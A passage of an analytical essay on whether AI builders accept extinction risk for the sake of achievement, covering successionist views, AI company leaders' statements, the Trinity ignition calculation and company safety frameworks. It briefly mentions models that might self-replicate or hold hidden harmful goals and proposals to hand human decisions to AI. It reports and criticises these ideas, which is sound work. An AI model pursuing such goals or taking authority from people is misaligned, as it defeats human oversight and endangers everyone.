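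Sutton does accept this outcome, though his acceptance depends on a major assumption. The reason he gives is the quality of the universe, not the glory of having built the machines. He also expresses pride, but he doesn't argue that the achievement is great enough to justify the deaths.

Elsewhere he plays down the danger. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports his view that politics drives part of the public's fear. He also thinks the proposed remedy would do more harm than the danger itself. "So many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control," he said in remarks reported by NUS News, and he believes such control would stifle cooperation, which he considers the source of all good things.

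Sutton told Patel that it is very important for change to be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with letting AIs wipe out humanity, because hardly anyone would agree to that. If he applied the condition strictly, he would have to oppose any gamble with extinction that people had not agreed to. He could reply that, as he reminded Patel, most people have never had much say over atom bombs or governments, but that does not justify making the world worse.

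Of these writers, only Sutton says in his own words that human extinction might be acceptable. The virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier told Price that he often hears AI researchers say people should get out of the way. He said that few of them believe it, but that those few are "in stations of great influence". Published texts may understate how many people hold this view. Michael Druggan lost his job at xAI after posting opinions of this kind, which may have discouraged other employees from publishing theirs.

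### Opening the last door

The literary critic George Steiner accepted the danger more openly than any of these writers, and for reasons closer to the achievement argument. His 1971 book about the decline of Western culture draws on Béla Bartók's opera *Bluebeard's Castle*, in which a new bride, Judith, insists on opening every locked door in her husband's castle. Shalizi's review of the book, titled *In Bluebeard's Castle*, quotes Steiner's prediction that we shall "open the last door in the castle" even if it leads to things beyond human understanding and control, and perhaps for that very reason. Steiner calls opening doors "the tragic merit of our identity" and thinks it is "no mean thing" to see that inquiry might destroy us and to continue.

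Steiner was writing about science in general, and his sentence is partly a forecast, since he writes "I expect". But he admires what he forecasts, and he values daring for its own sake, without promising that it will bring cures or a happier universe.

Steiner's own account of art gives a reason to hesitate. He thinks great artists make a "gamble on transcendence", giving up ordinary comforts in the hope that their work will outlast them. They address people who aren't born yet, so extinction would end the gamble for every artist at once. Artists also risk mainly their own lives, as Judith does. She ends up shut behind the last door, but her curiosity leaves nobody else in the castle worse off.

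Shalizi, a physicist when he wrote the review, says he grew sceptical and noticed gaps in the argument when he was away from the book, but was captivated again when he went back to it. His experience is a useful warning about the whole genre, because a reader can be moved by a sentence about doors or dancing stars without learning anything about the odds of catastrophe.

### If machines carry on the work

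Sutton's talk of offspring suggests the successionist answer to the problem of extinction, which is that the end of humanity doesn't waste what people have done if AI carries on their work. The roboticist Hans Moravec popularized the idea in *Mind Children* (1988), where he expected intelligent machines to inherit human culture without human genes. People would benefit from the machines' work for a while and then, like aged parents, "silently fade away". Scheffler worried that projects lose their point when nobody comes after us, but Moravec would reply that intelligent machines will succeed us.

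Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly holds a similar view. In *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Landymore cites physicist Max Tegmark's recollection of a 2015 party for Elon Musk, where Page argued that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Slashdot's excerpt dates the conversation to 2017, the year Tegmark's book came out. According to the excerpt, Page also thought it would be wrong to restrain digital minds and wanted the best minds to win. One guest's memory of the argument is some evidence that Page would welcome digital successors, but it doesn't establish what chance of extinction he would accept.

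Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, takes a more guarded position. He says human extinction would be a devastating tragedy, and he doesn't want AI to replace anyone by force. But he denies that extinction would destroy all future value, because an AI civilization could still spread across the galaxies. He therefore thinks preventing extinction should not override every other goal, and that faster AI could be worth a slightly higher risk if it brought medical advances that saved many people alive today. He adds that people who would pause AI even if billions died early for lack of new medicine are the ones who undervalue the living.

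The gain Barnett hopes for is lives saved, so his argument belongs with Bostrom's rather than the Cosmists'. He uses succession only to argue that the possible loss would be smaller. How much smaller depends on what the successors would be like, and the break-even formula shows how much this affects the result.

Suppose again that not gambling is worth 1, success is worth 10 and an empty universe is worth 0. The break-even risk is 90 percent. Now suppose that an AI that kills everyone has a 5 percent chance of building a civilization as good as success would have been. Extinction is then worth 0.5 on average, and the break-even risk rises to about 95 percent. If the chance of good successors is 10 percent, extinction is worth 1, as much as not gambling, and no risk is too high. But the machines might also be miserable. If there is also a 10 percent chance that their civilization is as bad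 as success is good, the two possibilities cancel out and the break-even risk returns to 90 percent.

A small change in someone's guess about humanity's machine successors can remove the limit on how much risk that person will accept. The guess has to cover at least whether the machines would care about what people cared about and whether they would be conscious, and nobody has good evidence for any particular guess.

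Successionists often compare AIs to children to make shared values seem likely. Sutton asked Price whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. They wouldn't, but they spend about twenty years raising the child, who starts with a human brain and a need for affection. In the interview, Patel said that the Nazis were human, yet people would still worry about handing power to a generation of Nazis. He suggested giving AIs good values, as parents try to do with children, and Sutton asked whether there are any universal values to give them. If there aren't, the machines would be less likely to continue humanity's work, since they might not value science or music at all.

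The AI entrepreneur Daniel Faggella thinks the purpose of AI development should be to create a "worthy successor" to humanity, and an AI that killed everyone while pursuing a trivial goal would not qualify. Anyone who takes this standard seriously has to find out what a machine values before releasing it, which safety researchers also want to know.

Consciousness matters to achievement as well as to wellbeing. If machines with no will or experience prove new theorems for a million years, the theorems will be true, but there may be nobody who has achieved or understood anything. Price's Cheerful Apocalyptics say that silicon and living tissue are only different materials for consciousness. Even if they are right that silicon can support consciousness, the machines that happen to survive us might not be conscious.

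Even if the machines pass both tests, many people would still object, because they are attached to human beings and not only to what human beings do. A man whose daughter is dying takes no comfort in the fact that a cleverer girl next door plays the same violin pieces. Sutton would answer that the father could choose to see the neighbour as kin. But Sutton finds it puzzling that such a strong feeling could be a choice, and a person who can't give it up has no reason to accept the exchange.

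Extinction by AI would kill eight billion people and end humanity's future, and successors could at most make up for the lost future. This is why Barnett still calls extinction a tragedy. Landymore objects that successionists say humanity has no special importance, yet give it the task of bringing higher minds into the universe. If people have no special importance in the cosmos, it is unclear why they owe it anything.

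### Whether utilitarians are the greater danger

*Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 9, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of successionist and argues that accelerationists are the wrong kind to worry about. Accelerationists want more intelligence and energy use, while utilitarians want the greatest total wellbeing, whichever beings experience it. If AIs could feel far more pleasure than people from the same resources, a strict utilitarian would give the resources to AIs and, if necessary, accept human extinction. The essay holds that utilitarians are more dangerous because they are more common among AI leaders and their theory sounds kind.

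Its main numbers come from Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley. He estimates that about 5 percent of AI professionals think humanity should accept extinction because AI will be fitter to survive, and that about 10 percent are comfortable with extinction because they believe AI will be morally superior and the universe better off without us.

These percentages are one man's impressions. The essay cites no survey, and someone who knew different people might have reversed them. They describe AI professionals in general, so they don't support the essay's claim about leaders. Also, not everyone in the second group is a utilitarian. A person could expect AIs to be morally superior because they would be more honest or keep their promises better, without considering total pleasure.

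The rest of the evidence is about ideas and personal connections. The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have considered a compromise in which AIs that would gain enormously from resources receive 99.99 percent of everything and humans 0.01 percent. The utilitarian Matthew Adelstein wants to hand control to "philosophically reflective AIs". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, shared a house in 2016 with Holden Karnofsky, a founder of leading effective altruist organizations. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Amanda Askell, who leads work on the character of Anthropic's models, was married to Will MacAskill, another of the movement's founders.

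These people could fairly reply that sharing a kitchen with people who hold a moral theory doesn't make anyone adopt it. The essay grants that perhaps none of them would endorse human extinction. They could add that 0.01 percent of the cosmos is a generous share. By de Garis's count, 0.01 percent of the stars in our galaxy alone would be 20 million. Most people would be glad to be alive and have that much, though the essay calls it a terrarium.

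A utilitarian also has an unusually strong reason to be patient. If a blissful future could last a billion years, waiting ten years to make AI safer would shorten it by one part in a hundred million, while an AI that killed everyone and felt nothing would eliminate it. So a consistent utilitarian should be far more cautious than Andreessen about launching a machine that nobody understands.

That reply doesn't cover every case. Suppose researchers became sure that AIs were conscious and much happier than people, and voters then decided to keep AIs under human control for good. In the essay, utilitarians release the AIs anyway, at some risk to humanity, and this could well be the right choice under their theory. The essay is right that people who care about human survival can't rely on utilitarianism to protect it. But it doesn't show that anyone at an AI company would act on the theory in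 such a case, and many people who hold a moral theory balk when following it would mean doing something terrible.

Critch's 5 percent would accept extinction because species come and go, and his 10 percent because the successors would be better than we are. He does not describe either group as wanting to take the risk because building the machines would be a magnificent achievement, so even if his two figures were exact, we could not use them to estimate how common the achievement argument is.

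## What AI company leaders say about the risk they take

Critch was guessing about AI professionals in general, but the heads of the leading AI companies have spoken publicly about the danger of their own work. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Häggström argues that they have said so much about the risk that ignorance of it can't explain their conduct.

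### Elon Musk

Musk, whose rocket company SpaceX now includes his AI company xAI, has changed his tone more than the others. IT之家's Chinese news report *马斯克：值得承担致命AI风险，AI最有可能带来全民富足* (2026) recounts that in 2014 he compared developing AI to summoning a demon. In March 2025 he still put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. By July 2026 he told The Economist only that the risk was "not zero" and that he had decided to look on the bright side.

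The reward Musk describes is an "age of amazing abundance", in which anyone can have anything they think of. In the interview transcript *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he gives two reasons for going on. First, he sees no way to stop AI's momentum, so people may as well "enjoy the ride". Second, even if there were a stop button, perhaps "we probably shouldn't press it", because he thinks abundance is the most likely outcome.

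The first reason is resignation, while the second is a weak defence of the gamble. A rocket with a 20 percent chance of exploding will most likely fly safely, but hardly anyone would board it. When the interviewer asked Musk whether he would, he said yes, but added that all anyone can do about AI is make a bad outcome less likely. His answer leaves open whether he would take the risk if he could avoid it.

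Musk also said that the universe will eventually grow cold and lifeless, so life is "all about the journey, because the destination is terrible". The interviewer objected that ten years is not very long. If the journey is what matters, an AI that kills everyone in 2036 would prevent nearly all of it.

Musk's larger purpose sounds closer to the achievement argument. In an interview with Tablet magazine on December 1, 2026, he said that the meaning of life is to expand consciousness and understand the universe, according to AGI 2050's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation. He thinks humans may be only the program that starts up digital superintelligence, but he sides with humans and wants the machines to look after them. Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026) reports that he described his mission as carrying *human* consciousness into the far future. Human extinction would defeat that mission,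 no matter how much the machines understood. In the Tablet interview, he again said that the chance of a superintelligence destroying all or nearly all of humanity was not zero, according to 观察者网's *马斯克：AI失控毁灭人类，可能性并非为零* (2026).

### "Alive to see it happen"

Musk made his best-known remark on the subject on July 9, 2025, in a livestream presenting xAI's model Grok 4 (*Musk makes grand promises about Grok 4*). He said he had been "at times kind of worried" about intelligence far beyond our own and whether it would be bad or good for humanity. He thought it would most likely be good, but he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be, because he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen".

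In the remark, Musk says he wants to witness the arrival of superintelligence and doesn't mention building anything. He could still have watched if OpenAI had created it or visitors from space had delivered it. People will cross an ocean to see an eclipse for the same reason, even though an eclipse is nobody's achievement. Musk certainly admired what his company was building, too. PinkNews' *Elon Musk unveils Grok 4 in the wake of Nazi controversy* (2025) reports that he expected Grok to discover useful technologies and perhaps new physics, and told viewers to "let that sink in".

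Wanting to witness something is a poor reason to risk other people's lives, since the satisfaction is the witness's own. It also makes little sense if a machine kills everyone suddenly, because there would be little time to watch. Musk may have had a milder disaster in mind. In *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, Hetzner (2025) reports that Musk wondered at the same event what purpose people would have once machines did all the work.

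The word "reconciled" suggests another reading, since people reconcile themselves to things they can't prevent. Musk may have taken AI's arrival as given and meant only that he would rather be alive than dead when it happened. On this reading, his remark doesn't show that he would choose to bring AI about.

This seems the most natural reading, and it fits what Musk said a year later about having no way to stop AI. On this reading, the remark expresses resignation and curiosity rather than a claim that achievement justifies the danger. But it sounds less innocent because Musk is building AI himself. He was 54 at the time, and a person who insists on being there to see it has a selfish reason to hurry, like the 60-year-old engineer whose odds appear earlier. Musk did not give this as his reason for hurrying.

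### Sam Altman

Altman has described the danger vividly without giving a percentage. In 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes this line in support of a ban. In 2023 he said the worst case was "lights out for all of us". He also thought the good case was so good that anyone describing it would sound crazy. In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he expects faster science and higher productivity to improve people's lives enormously.

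Altman gave his reason for taking part when he emailed Musk in May 2015. He wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI that December, and the email became public when Musk later sued OpenAI.

### Dario Amodei

In 2023 Amodei said there was a 10 to 25 percent chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". In September 2025 he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent. These estimates include people misusing AI and disasters that some people would survive, so they are not estimates of extinction. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, from September 2026, reports an estimate of extinction, but it comes from one of Amodei's employees.

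The benefits Amodei cites are mostly medical. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he hopes that AI will fit up to a century of progress in biology into a decade or less, and so eliminate most cancers and prevent most infectious diseases. He has said that his father died of an illness that doctors learned to treat much better a few years later. Like the researcher whose mother has Alzheimer's disease, he would presumably be delighted if ordinary drugs achieved the same results, and he would then lose his main reason for accepting the risk.

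In the same essay, Amodei warns against the attitude de Garis describes. He says he dislikes it when AI company leaders talk as if they were prophets leading their people to salvation, and he thinks it is dangerous to see technological goals in religious terms.

Amodei's reason for building AI that he considers dangerous is that somebody less careful would otherwise build it first. VandeHei (2026) reports in *How to think about the AI gods* that Amodei has compared himself to the physicist Leo Szilard. Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction and urged colleagues to keep it secret. He later helped start the American bomb programme because he feared that Germany would build the weapon, and then tried to restrain the bomb's use.

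### Demis Hassabis

Hassabis has declined to put a number on the danger. In a July 2025 podcast interview, he said only that it was above zero and probably not negligible. DeepMind's early motto was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, which comes close to aiming to complete science. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins.

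Yet Hassabis has shown the least desire to move fast. According to VandeHei, he expected scientists and world leaders to oversee AI's development in a laboratory, and to show it to the public only after it had solved big problems. VandeHei describes him as a scientist whom competitors have forced into a race he never wanted. If that is right, the leader whose stated goal is the grandest scientific achievement would have preferred to reach it slowly, and a delay does little to lessen an achievement.

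### Something "technically sweet"

A famous statement about scientists and dangerous inventions comes from Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. At a 1954 hearing on his security clearance, questioners asked him why he had opposed the hydrogen bomb and then stopped opposing it. He answered that "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it", and that you argue about what to do with it only after it works.

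In October 1949 Oppenheimer chaired a committee of scientists that advised against rushing to build the hydrogen bomb. The design they had then was doubtful. In 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found one that would work, and Oppenheimer testified that it was so sweet that nobody could argue about the technical side. But the new design did not address the warning he and most of the committee had also given in 1949, that such a bomb might become a weapon of genocide.

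Oppenheimer made this remark under hostile questioning about his loyalty, and he was describing how scientists, himself included, behave. He did not claim that an elegant design makes a weapon worth its dangers. He was also describing a smaller pleasure than de Garis's awe, the kind a neat solution to a crossword can give. A grand achievement can be too ugly and laborious to give that pleasure. Still, the remark is good evidence that a technical success can lead people to go ahead despite a moral objection they have not answered.

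Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make today's AI possible, said at a meeting in London in 2015 that he expected governments to use advanced AI to terrorize people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, then. According to The New Yorker, Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

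This is the clearest admission by a leading AI researcher that the appeal of discovery outweighed his worries. But Hinton thought at the time that human-level machines were many decades away, so he was not accepting an immediate risk of extinction. He left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger. The New York Times reported then that he had stopped paraphrasing Oppenheimer's line when people asked about his work. He now consoled himself with what he called the normal excuse, that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't.

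### Four explanations and a possible fifth

Hinton's excuse is the first of Häggström's four explanations for why company leaders continue:

1. If we don't build it, someone else will.
2. It is important for humanity that our company gets there before the others.
3. We can handle the danger in time.
4. Companies and markets reward going ahead in the short term.

Häggström illustrates the first explanation with Altman's 2019 remark that "technology happens because it is possible". The second has shaped the whole industry. DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for everyone's benefit. OpenAI's founders didn't trust DeepMind, and Anthropic and xAI both grew out of distrust of OpenAI. Musk now says that founding OpenAI as a counterweight to Google unintentionally sped up AI. The third explanation is what Häggström calls a "macho" company culture. He adds that explaining the leaders'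 behaviour does not excuse it.

These reasons can explain why someone would accept a lot of risk, without any appeal to greatness. If we treat Amodei's whole 25 percent as a risk of extinction, and value extinction at 0 and a future without AI at 1, the gamble breaks even when success is worth about 1.33. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases could easily value success that highly. Waiting until AI is safer would normally be better, but if a rival would take the same 25 percent risk next month anyway, one company's waiting wouldn't prevent it.

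The first explanation covers why a company's stopping would do little good, but not why the company would take part. Even if thieves are certain to empty an unlocked jewellery shop tonight, a passer-by who robs it first must still want the jewels. The company's motive could be profit, concern for safety or the wish to do something magnificent.

That wish can be hard to detect behind the second explanation, because leaders who simply want to be first act the same way as leaders who think they should be first because they are the most careful. A win by an equally careful rival should disappoint only those who want the achievement for themselves. The wish can also be part of the third explanation. Controlling a superintelligence would be one of the hardest things anyone has done, so an engineer who longs to do it has a motive for believing it can be done.

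Häggström added something like a fifth explanation in 2026, when he wrote that Amodei is probably driven more by "glory and ambition" than by commercial incentives. His evidence is the end of Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), where he thinks Amodei presents himself as a superhero leading humanity through danger. The passage is stirring, but Amodei credits humanity, not himself, with the courage to prevail, so it is weak evidence of what drives him. Häggström had also earlier called speculation about other people's psychology "fraught".

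Achievement probably belongs on the list as a separate item, because of Hinton's admission rather than anything these four leaders have said. It would explain why talented people enter the field and find it hard to leave. The other four items on the list better explain why companies move so fast once they are in the field.

### Support for slowing down

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei still thought it unrealistic to stop AI or slow it down much. By September he had published a plan for doing so, which Huamani describes in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Amodei wanted independent evaluators to have the same kind of access as employees, and companies to coordinate with the help of democratic governments. He also wanted to seek cooperation from authoritarian governments. He admitted that this would be hard, but said "we owe it to humanity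 to try".

Altman agreed that AI progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be", though still rapid, and said that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Hassabis thought the direction was right and had already proposed an industry-funded body to set standards and test models. Musk wrote "Dario is right", two months after suggesting that nobody should press a stop button.

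Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia opposed a coordinated slowdown. Zuckerberg said that legal liability already gives companies a reason to be safe, and Huang said that market forces do. Neither cited the glory of the goal as a reason. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was furthest from making that argument, saying that AI that does not help humanity and stay under human control is "not worth pursuing".

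These statements count against the idea that the leaders would accept any danger for the sake of achievement. They don't show that the leaders are indifferent to achievement, because a slower project can still succeed and Altman was clear that he did not mean stopping. A coordinated slowdown would also suit companies that are already ahead. Supporting one requires little sacrifice until somebody has to delay a product, so the statements are most useful for assessing the first explanation, that leaders continue only because others would. If that explanation is right, they should slow down once their rivals verifiably do.

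### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

On November 25, 2026, Axios published a report on a different question, whether people should let superintelligent AI make decisions for them. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) describes a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will hand over authority to AI and in many cases should. It includes similar remarks by Amodei, who said in February that when lives or safety depend on a decision, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. A company slide from several years earlier described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

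Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he said AI should answer to "legitimate democratic processes", and that letting it govern society is different from letting it drive a car or design a cancer drug. He accused rivals of using phrases like "human control" as "vibes-based" positioning while building much the same products. Earlier that month, Altman had called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea".

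The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. His distinction is consistent with many of those remarks, since a car that decides when to brake isn't governing anyone. It fits less well with his suggestion in *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI systems might one day distribute resources according to what they think people should be rewarded for, which comes close to governing. He offered this only as one possible future economy, with rules that could come from human values.

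Mills reports that the case for a handover to AI is based on welfare. Once AI prevents disasters better than people can, more people will die if we refuse its help. Someone who prized human achievement would have reason to object. In 2024 Amodei predicted that AI systems would lead research and direct human scientists, much as professors now direct graduate students. By Bradford's account, those scientists would probably achieve less. If Amodei welcomes that future, he seems to care more about finding cures than about whether humans find them.

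His denial is also evidence that he is not a successionist, because a person who wants democracies to govern AI presumably wants people to go on existing. But it isn't evidence of how much risk he would accept, because a builder can sincerely want to keep control of a machine and still think there is a sizeable chance of losing it.

### What quotations can show

A quotation can show what someone knew and was willing to say on a given day, but it needs careful checking. For example, the website that published Musk's interview with The Economist said in its summary that he maintained there was a 10 to 20 percent chance that killer robots would wipe out humanity. In the transcript, the interviewer supplies that figure, and Musk says only that the risk isn't zero.

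Leaders' motives are harder to establish, because they speak to investors, regulators, recruits and voters, who like to hear different reasons. Promising cures offends almost nobody, but admitting to a craving for glory would be embarrassing, so leaders probably talk too much about cures and too little about glory for their statements to reflect their motives accurately. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* says that Musk's decision to look on the bright side "conveniently serves his own interests". He could still be sincere, since motivated reasoning lets people believe what suits them. Journalists' portraits don't establish leaders' motives either. VandeHei's account summarizes another writer's interpretation and calls Altman's purpose a "mystery".

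In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing and help if a careful project with good values came close to building human-level AI first. Keeping that promise would mean giving up the achievement even though humanity would still get the technology, so OpenAI's choice could help show which of the two matters more to its leaders. OpenAI is still competing, which could mean that its leaders want to be first or that they don't think any rival is careful enough.

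## How AI companies set the risk they will accept

AI companies also publish rules about when they will hold back a model. Scientists first faced the problem behind those rules before the Trinity atomic test of July 1945, when they had to decide how much risk of killing everyone was acceptable.

### Three in a million

The physicists feared for the atmosphere because air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei that collide violently enough can fuse and release energy. If one region of air gained more energy this way than it lost, it could ignite the next region, and the reaction might spread around the world.

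Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller studied the question by comparing the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that hot electrons would radiate away. Where they were unsure of a quantity, they deliberately exaggerated the danger. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was smallest at around 100 billion degrees, where the losses were about 1.6 times the gains. By their figures, narrowing the margin that far would require heating a sphere of air more than 50 metres in radius to that temperature, which would take the complete burning of over a thousand tonnes of bomb material. The Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

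They still called for more work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. They also warned that a reaction that died out after a few hundred metres might still cause a worldwide catastrophe by contaminating the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, later expressed no such doubts. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes him as saying in 1991 that Konopinski had shown that igniting the atmosphere was "incredibly impossible".

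Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb programme's laboratory in Chicago, is the only person reported to have set a limit. The novelist Pearl Buck wrote in 1959, after interviewing him, that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. She added that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

This story is doubtful. Buck published it 14 years after the test, and the physicists' written calculation compares energies without giving any probability, so the source of a figure just under three in a million is unclear. Bethe rejected the story in 1976. Compton also seems to have had a stricter limit. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes him as saying it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run the chance of ending humanity.

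Compton's limit of three in a million, if genuine, is very low by the standards of the AI debate. Aaronson's 2 percent is nearly 7,000 times higher. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so Compton's limit amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. Under the break-even formula, it would mean that the bomb added only three millionths to the value of everything else. Someone who feared that Hitler would get the bomb first almost certainly valued it more than that. Compton probably thought that a risk to everyone had to be negligible before anyone could take it, and was not calculating expected value.

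Häggström compares the physicists' call for more work with a passage OpenAI published when it released GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, but that "further research is needed". In both cases, people went ahead while admitting they had more to find out. But the physicists could work from known laws and assume the worst at each step, while nobody has equations that predict what a language model will do.

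### What the companies promise

A safety framework is an AI company's published rules on which dangers it tests for and when it will hold back a model. The frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind discussed here each list capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and describe the precautions that should accompany them. None gives a probability of catastrophe that the company would tolerate.

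Anthropic used to promise more than it does now. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company committed not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its precautions kept the risks "below acceptable levels", though it didn't say what level was acceptable. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, the company had committed from the start to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time.

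Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July and was the current version listed on December 2, separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The recommendations for the industry are much more demanding. For example, Anthropic recommends that before using AI that could automate AI research, a developer should make a strong argument that even its own chief executive could not use the system to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

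It gives competition as its reason. If one careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This is a reasonable worry, but it would apply to any promise that slows a company down. A company that accepts this reasoning can promise to stop only when stopping wouldn't let a rival get ahead.

Anthropic has written almost exactly that condition into the policy. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model can show that its risks are contained and Anthropic's own precautions are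 worse than theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race with a careless rival. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, and it says it would "strongly consider" doing so, without promising to.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a firmer condition for halting development. It sorts dangerous capabilities into "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards the model requires. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in February 2025, is looser. If the available precautions aren't enough for a dangerous capability, the company may put development or release on hold.

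Both companies also allow their precautions to depend on what rivals do. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, say publicly that it was relaxing them, and judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Google DeepMind says its adoption of the precautions may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones.

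The companies differ most in how much weight they give a model's benefits. OpenAI's test for release is whether its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, so a very useful model isn't allowed more risk. Google DeepMind wants to balance lower risk against access and innovation. Anthropic goes furthest, because the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months must explain whether it believes the risks are "justified by corresponding benefits". This is the same reasoning as the break-even formula, but without numbers, so a reader can't tell whether Anthropic would accept a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe for a better coding assistant, or a 5 percent chance for a cure for cancer.

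Words such as "low" don't specify how much risk a company will accept. In its headings, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) calls it "very unlikely" that the company's models have severe harmful goals that nobody has noticed, and "somewhat likely" that precautions would prevent a catastrophe if the models did have such goals. On the scale that American intelligence agencies use, "very unlikely" means a chance of 5 to 20 percent, while an engineer might use the same words for one in a million. Anthropic may well mean something close to the engineer's figure, but wording that people can read in such different ways does little to limit the risk the company can accept.

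### Limits in nuclear power and aviation

Other dangerous industries do have numerical safety standards. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that a nearby resident's risk of being promptly killed by a nuclear plant accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of their risk of being killed by all other accidents. It also aims for no more than one badly damaged core per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Aircraft makers must show that any failure that would destroy an airliner has a chance of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour.

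Engineers can work with such numbers because they have records of how often pumps, valves and engines fail. They can combine these into an estimate for a whole reactor or aircraft and compare it with what happens over millions of hours of operation. Even so, nuclear engineers have sometimes been badly wrong about combinations of failures they had not considered. AI companies have no record of AI catastrophes to work from, and no one could measure how often extinction happens because it can happen only once.

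In 2024 Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, researchers on AI governance, proposed that AI companies first state how much risk is tolerable, then use that figure to work out which capabilities call for which safeguards. Companies would base daily decisions mainly on capabilities, because testing whether a model can design a virus is much more reliable than estimating the chance of a pandemic.

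Setting a tolerable risk first lets a company work out how effective its safeguards must be. Suppose the tolerable chance of a pandemic caused with a model's help is 1 in 10,000 a year. Experts think that 1,000 people a year would try to cause one, each with a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding. Without safeguards, the yearly risk would be about 1 in 1,000, so the safeguards have to stop at least nine attempts in ten. If the experts later decide that 10,000 people would try, the safeguards have to stop 99 in 100. Every input is a guess, but critics can challenge each one separately. If the company doesn't set a tolerable risk first, its own judgment determines which safeguards count as adequate.

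Companies may omit a number because they sincerely think any figure would give a false impression of precision, because they don't want to publish one that would alarm people, or for both reasons. A company that announced a tolerable extinction risk of 1 percent would make front-page news, and one that announced a risk of one in a million would have to prove that it met that standard.

### One model or the whole enterprise

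The aviation limit is also useful because of how regulators derived it. They started with the accident rate for the whole aircraft, which was then about one serious accident per million hours of flight. About a tenth of those accidents came from failures in the aircraft's systems, so they decided that new designs should have no more than one such accident in ten million hours. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 systems that could fail catastrophically and divided the allowance among them, which gave each system a limit of one in a billion per hour of flight.

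AI companies mostly decide whether risk is acceptable one model at a time. Since the risks add up, a series of individually acceptable releases can be unacceptable as a whole. A limit on the risk from AI development as a whole has to cover every model from every company, including models used only internally. It would also have to cover the speed of development, because a company may make each model reasonably safe but build them too fast for anyone to learn from one before the next arrives.

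Anthropic's Risk Reports assess the combined risk from all its publicly available models and some internal ones. But each report covers only the company's situation at one time, and the policy doesn't limit the total risk over ten years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes a plan to go further. In an October roadmap, the company said that rules against releasing dangerous models may need an addition that addresses the pace of research.

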